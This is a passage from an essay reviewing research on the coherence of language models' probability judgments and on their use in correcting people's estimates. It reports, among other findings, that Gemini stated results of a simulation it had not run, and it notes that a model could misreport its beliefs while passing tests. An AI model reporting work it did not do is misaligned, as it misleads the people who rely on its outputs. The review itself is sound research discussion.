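| Leake's epistemic state prior | Claims that fit with her other claims | Some of the conflict between her claims | Beliefs that fit together are better than beliefs that don't |
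| Christiano's learning the prior | Her sense of what is plausible | Beliefs that the data contradict | Her judgments of plausibility are sound, and she lacks only the time to study the data |
| Statements as evidence | The fact that she said it | Her figure, unless it tracks the state of the plane | The AI's prior, and its choice of what to record as fact, are reasonable |

Her refusal to fly is harder to interpret because, like a bet, it depends on her wants as well as her beliefs. Suppose the trip is worth $500 to her. If the chance of a crash were 1 in 1,000, refusing would make sense for anyone who valued her life at more than $500,000. At 1 in 10 million, refusing would make sense only if she valued her life at more than $5 billion, or disliked the hours on board enough to pay over $500 to avoid them. The second explanation is quite believable for someone terrified of flying.

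Armstrong's model can represent this dislike because it covers goals as well as beliefs, but someone must still decide whether Clara's panic is a preference or a bias. Leake and Christiano concentrate on beliefs, so an AI using either method would need a separate account of what Clara wants. The system of Bengio and colleagues could treat her refusal as another event to explain, assigning some probability to fear as the cause and some to a mistaken belief.

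An AI could also show her the flight records, see whether her estimate changes, and then ask whether she would board a plane she knew could not crash. If she says she would still refuse, her 1 in 1,000 estimate may have been only a way of saying how frightened she is, and correcting it gives the AI no reason to book her a seat.

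## Are language models coherent enough to do the correcting?

To correct Clara, an AI has to compare her figures with one another and with the flight records. Its probabilities must therefore be consistent with one another, as Lindley, Tversky and Brown assumed their investigator's were. It also needs a good model of the errors people make. The obvious candidates for this task today are large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text and that companies then train further to answer questions.

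### The same errors as people

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2 to estimate probabilities for 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They put the answers into the sums that Costello and Watts had used on people, and found the same pattern of departures from zero. They also asked each question five times, and the answers varied most near one half, as people's do. The larger models were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

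The sums alone are weak evidence that models reach their answers the way people do, because answering 0.5 to every question would produce the same pattern. Still, a shared bias would make it harder to use a model to correct people's answers. If a person's underlying probability for an event is 0.05 but noise or caution raises their answer to 0.14, a model with the same bias may also answer 0.14, and comparing the two answers would not reveal the bias.

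### Reacting too weakly to evidence

A corrector also has to revise its probabilities properly. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, measured how well models do this with what they call the Bayesian coherence coefficient. Suppose a model has to guess whether a traveller is French or Norwegian, and then learns that she grew up beside a fjord. By Bayes' theorem,

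change in log-odds = log [P(evidence if Norwegian) / P(evidence if French)].

The researchers read all of these probabilities from the ones the model assigns to the relevant words. The coefficient is the correlation, over 6,460 cases, between the change the model's own figures require and the change it makes.

The models tested came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The coefficient rose from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model about a hundred times as large, and across all the models its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906.

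But a high correlation doesn't mean that the changes are the right size. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. All the models moved too little, and the large Qwen model moved on average only 0.48 times as far as its own figures implied it should. At that rate, evidence nine times as likely under one hypothesis as the other would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.74 instead of 0.90. Clara has the same fault in Armstrong's model. But the language models had at most about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and hadn't been further trained to answer questions, so these results may not hold for the systems people use today.

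### Separating noise from contradiction

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on problems that require reasoning through an unknown fact. In one problem, a textile plant may close. Several news sources have reported on it, some of them careful and some careless, and the model sees how often each has been right before. One paper, the Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. In separate conversations, the model gives the probability that the plant will close, that the Gazette is careful, and that the plant will close if the Gazette is careful or if it is careless. The correct answers satisfy

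0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307,

where 0.258 is the probability that the Gazette is careful and 0.307 is the probability that the plant will close. If a model got all the parts right but answered the direct question with 0.35, the gap between its two answers would be about 0.2 in log-odds.

Such a gap could be a real contradiction or just an effect of the wording. To find out which, Potash asked some of the questions in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the gaps for the three wordings are +0.4, −0.5 and +0.1, they average zero, so the model is unstable but not consistently wrong. If the gap is +0.3 every time, averaging the answers won't remove it.

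Averaging three wordings leaves some noise behind, so Potash subtracts it:

persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − noise²/3.

For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the three-wording averages have a typical size of 0.4. Noise alone would give the averages a typical size of about 0.29, so the persistent gap is √(0.16 − 0.083), or 0.28. These numbers are close to those for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

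| Model | Average gap | Noise from rewording | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Reasoning per answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
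| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 have average gaps of less than two percentage points, far smaller than most people's. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but averaging several answers would remove most of GLM's and leave much of Gemini's. Four models have a persistent gap that is unlikely to be due to chance, although GPT's is small. These gaps differ in direction from problem to problem, so no fixed correction would remove them. The estimates rest on only 83 cases, and the intervals are too wide to show how coherent Opus is.

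The models did well when the problem stated every probability and the task was a short calculation. They did worst when claims had several linked parts and the evidence was described in words such as "usually". On these problems, Gemini's average gap was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. This is a problem for using the models to correct human judgments, because people mostly describe their evidence in such words.

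When Potash compared three wordings of the same question, the answers were no more coherent for the wording that drew the longest reasoning than for the other two.

A large gap is still a useful warning that the direct answer may be wrong. Within each model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were on average two to five times as far from the truth as those with a gap below 0.1. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be right. But the gap doesn't show which answer is wrong. When the gap was large, the figure built from the parts was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time for Gemini, but only 28 percent of the time for Haiku. Anyone correcting a model's probabilities therefore still has to decide which answer to trust, as they would with a person's.

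### Which number does the model believe?

The measured incoherence also depends on how a researcher gets a probability out of a model. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial system that answers a question with a probability instead of text, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers used 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three labels. For each label, they asked whether it applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1.

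Jev's answers missed 1 by an average of 0.064. Qwen missed by 0.122 when asked to write down a probability, and by 0.293 when the researchers instead read the probability it assigned to "yes" as its next word. With the second method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The researchers had switched off Qwen's ability to reason before answering, so these figures may not reflect the model at its best.

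Jev's errors looked more human, because its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and support theory predicts this kind of excess for people. The likeness is only partial, since neither system showed the unpacking effect. Jev's contradictions were also about five times as large as the variation between repeated answers would produce, so noise can't be the main cause.

A model's decisions can reveal another set of probabilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave patient records to GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. They asked each model in one conversation how likely a disease was, and in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

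Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 0.30 chance of heart disease but diagnoses only half of them. If 40 percent of the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill and only 20 percent of the others do, the model's decisions contain information missing from its stated probability. Yamin and colleagues found such information for every model on every task, though the amount was usually modest. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15 percent for Llama.

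The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction as their stated probabilities rose, so the stated probabilities describe something that guides behaviour. But a model that did well on these tests didn't always do well on a separate test of coherence. An engineer who wants a corrector's probabilities must therefore choose between numbers that may differ, as an investigator must with a person. Passing the tests also wouldn't show that a stated probability is sincere, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sophisticated enough model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

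### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of training can make language models coherent. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, then outputs either the most likely word or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. When asked how likely an event is, it picks the most likely answer to that question, and the most likely answers to related questions can be inconsistent with each other.

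Suppose that at most one of two companies, A and B, can win a contract, and that a model splits its probability among three hypotheses about their chances.

| | Weight | A wins | B wins | A or B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

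The model's answers are 30 percent for A and 40 percent for B, because hypothesis 1 has the most weight. But its answer for "A or B" is 30 percent, because the other two hypotheses both give that figure and together outweigh the first. With tickets that pay $100, a bettor could make a guaranteed $40 from the model. A person with the same doubts would average the hypotheses, and averages of coherent probabilities are always coherent. Drawing answers at random makes the incoherence worse, since the model may use a different hypothesis each time. Goldstein gives a similar argument that a model's preferences will form cycles.

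The argument depends on the assumptions that the model's probabilities for different answers reflect what the answers mean, and that the model stays uncertain about which answer comes next. Goldstein defends the second assumption by noting that models learn from texts containing many different claims about likelihood, so training discourages extreme predictions.

This assumption doesn't hold for a model that calculates before it answers. Such a model could write down the three hypotheses and their weights, then begin the sum 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.06. Almost the only plausible continuation is then 0.21. The model is still predicting the next word, but it is now rightly nearly certain of it, because texts rarely contain a different answer to such a sum. Its design therefore doesn't force its final answers to conflict.

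But calculation can't guarantee that the model's answers agree, because the model has to write the weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 itself and may write different ones in another conversation. Goldstein's argument is therefore strongest when a model must supply its own judgments in separate conversations. He accepts that nothing in principle prevents a model from being coherent within a single conversation, since it can make each answer fit the earlier ones.

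### What calculation can fix

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested both situations by looking for Dutch books against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Their questions were about future events, such as whether a film would get a high rating. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, they could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for almost every model and law they tested. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma.

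We would expect this pattern from Goldstein's argument, and it held for Gemini even though Gemini reasons before it answers. But even a tiny contradiction allows a Dutch book, so the shares don't show how serious the contradictions were. Potash also used separate conversations, and the best models in his tests were nearly coherent on average. His problems supplied the evidence, which a model has to find for itself when asked about a future film.

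A model can also be coherent within each conversation without being consistent across conversations. Suppose the model in the table keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. If someone asks about A first, it gives 30 percent, which fits only hypothesis 1, so it must then give "A or B" 70 percent. If someone asks about "A or B" first, it gives 30 percent, which rules out hypothesis 1. Both conversations are coherent, but their probabilities for "A or B" differ by 40 points because of the order of the questions.

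Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models can apply Bayes' theorem to invented proteins, with every probability they needed in the prompt. In one example, the correct probabilities for two types of protein were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, but got the right answer with it. A harder version couldn't be solved exactly by hand, and Gemini needed to run a computer simulation for it.

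| Protein type | Correct probability | Gemini, reasoning only | Gemini, reasoning and running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

When Gemini could not run code, it correctly stated that it needed a simulation, but reported results without running one. When it could run code, it wrote a sound program and came close to the right answer.

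These results suggest that arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle. A model that can reason and run programs could carry out the calculations of Lindley, Tversky and Brown, or find the nearest coherent set of probabilities, better than most human investigators. Filbry and colleagues recommend that such a system keep an explicit record of its beliefs, so that it stays consistent across conversations and people can inspect the record. But the protein problems came with a complete account of how the evidence arises. For a plaintiff's forecast, someone must still supply that account by specifying how plaintiffs' answers differ from their beliefs and how their beliefs differ from the truth.

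### Models that predict people

Centaur is an ambitious attempt at a general model of human judgment. Marcel Binz and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a version of the language model Llama on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. On nearly all of the tasks, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the specialised models psychologists had built. It also still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task.

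Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people's behavior by working the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat up to 256 digits from memory, while most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to pick one particular option, but Centaur often still gave the answers people had given under the original instructions. It may therefore depend on patterns in familiar experiments, which would make its predictions less reliable for unfamiliar cases such as a lawsuit or a frightened passenger.

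Even a perfect Centaur would not separate beliefs from errors, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds for an observer who can predict everything a person will do. Such a model would predict the usual answer to the Linda problem whether the students misunderstood the question, misread their memories or sincerely held incoherent beliefs.

A good predictor could still help by estimating what would have happened under different conditions. Suppose it predicts that a woman will give the plaintiff a 0.70 chance of winning if she plays the plaintiff, and 0.50 if she plays the defendant. The gap of 0.20 measures how much her role affects her forecast. Suppose it also predicts that her forecast will rise from 0.50 to 0.70 if she reads a witness statement that favours the plaintiff. The two effects are the same size, and the predictions alone don't show that the first is a bias and the second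 is learning. An investigator has to add the very safe normative assumption that a witness statement is evidence about the judge's decision and a randomly assigned role is not. The predictions also don't show whether the woman's unbiased forecast is 0.50, 0.70 or something in between.

### Helping people to repair their own contradictions

A model could also leave the correction to the person, by pointing out a conflict and asking which answer to change. None of the coherence studies above tested this, because they examined the models' own probabilities, not people's. Their results suggest that current models could find such conflicts. With all the weather forecaster's figures in one conversation, a model that can calculate should easily find that 0.4 × 0.8 isn't 0.2. Choosing which figure to change is harder, and the disagreement between Gemini's and Haiku's errors shows that no simple rule,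 such as always trusting the parts over the whole, will work.

Conversations with a model can change what people believe. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the researchers told the model to argue against the theory, so the experiment measured persuasion towards an answer they had chosen. It didn't test whether people could use a model to find out which of their own beliefs they would give up.

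A direct test would have to distinguish deferring to the model from drawing on existing knowledge. An investigator could ask people for related probabilities about events whose outcomes will soon be known, then have a model show some of them real contradictions in their answers without suggesting a number. The model would show the others a false contradiction, such as a claim that the chances of rain and of a dry day should add up to 0.8. If both groups changed their figures equally often, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's online subjects did with sensible and senseless rules, they would be deferring to the model. If only the people shown real contradictions revised their figures, and the new figures were more accurate than both the old ones and a mechanical repair of the old ones, the model would have helped them use something they already knew.
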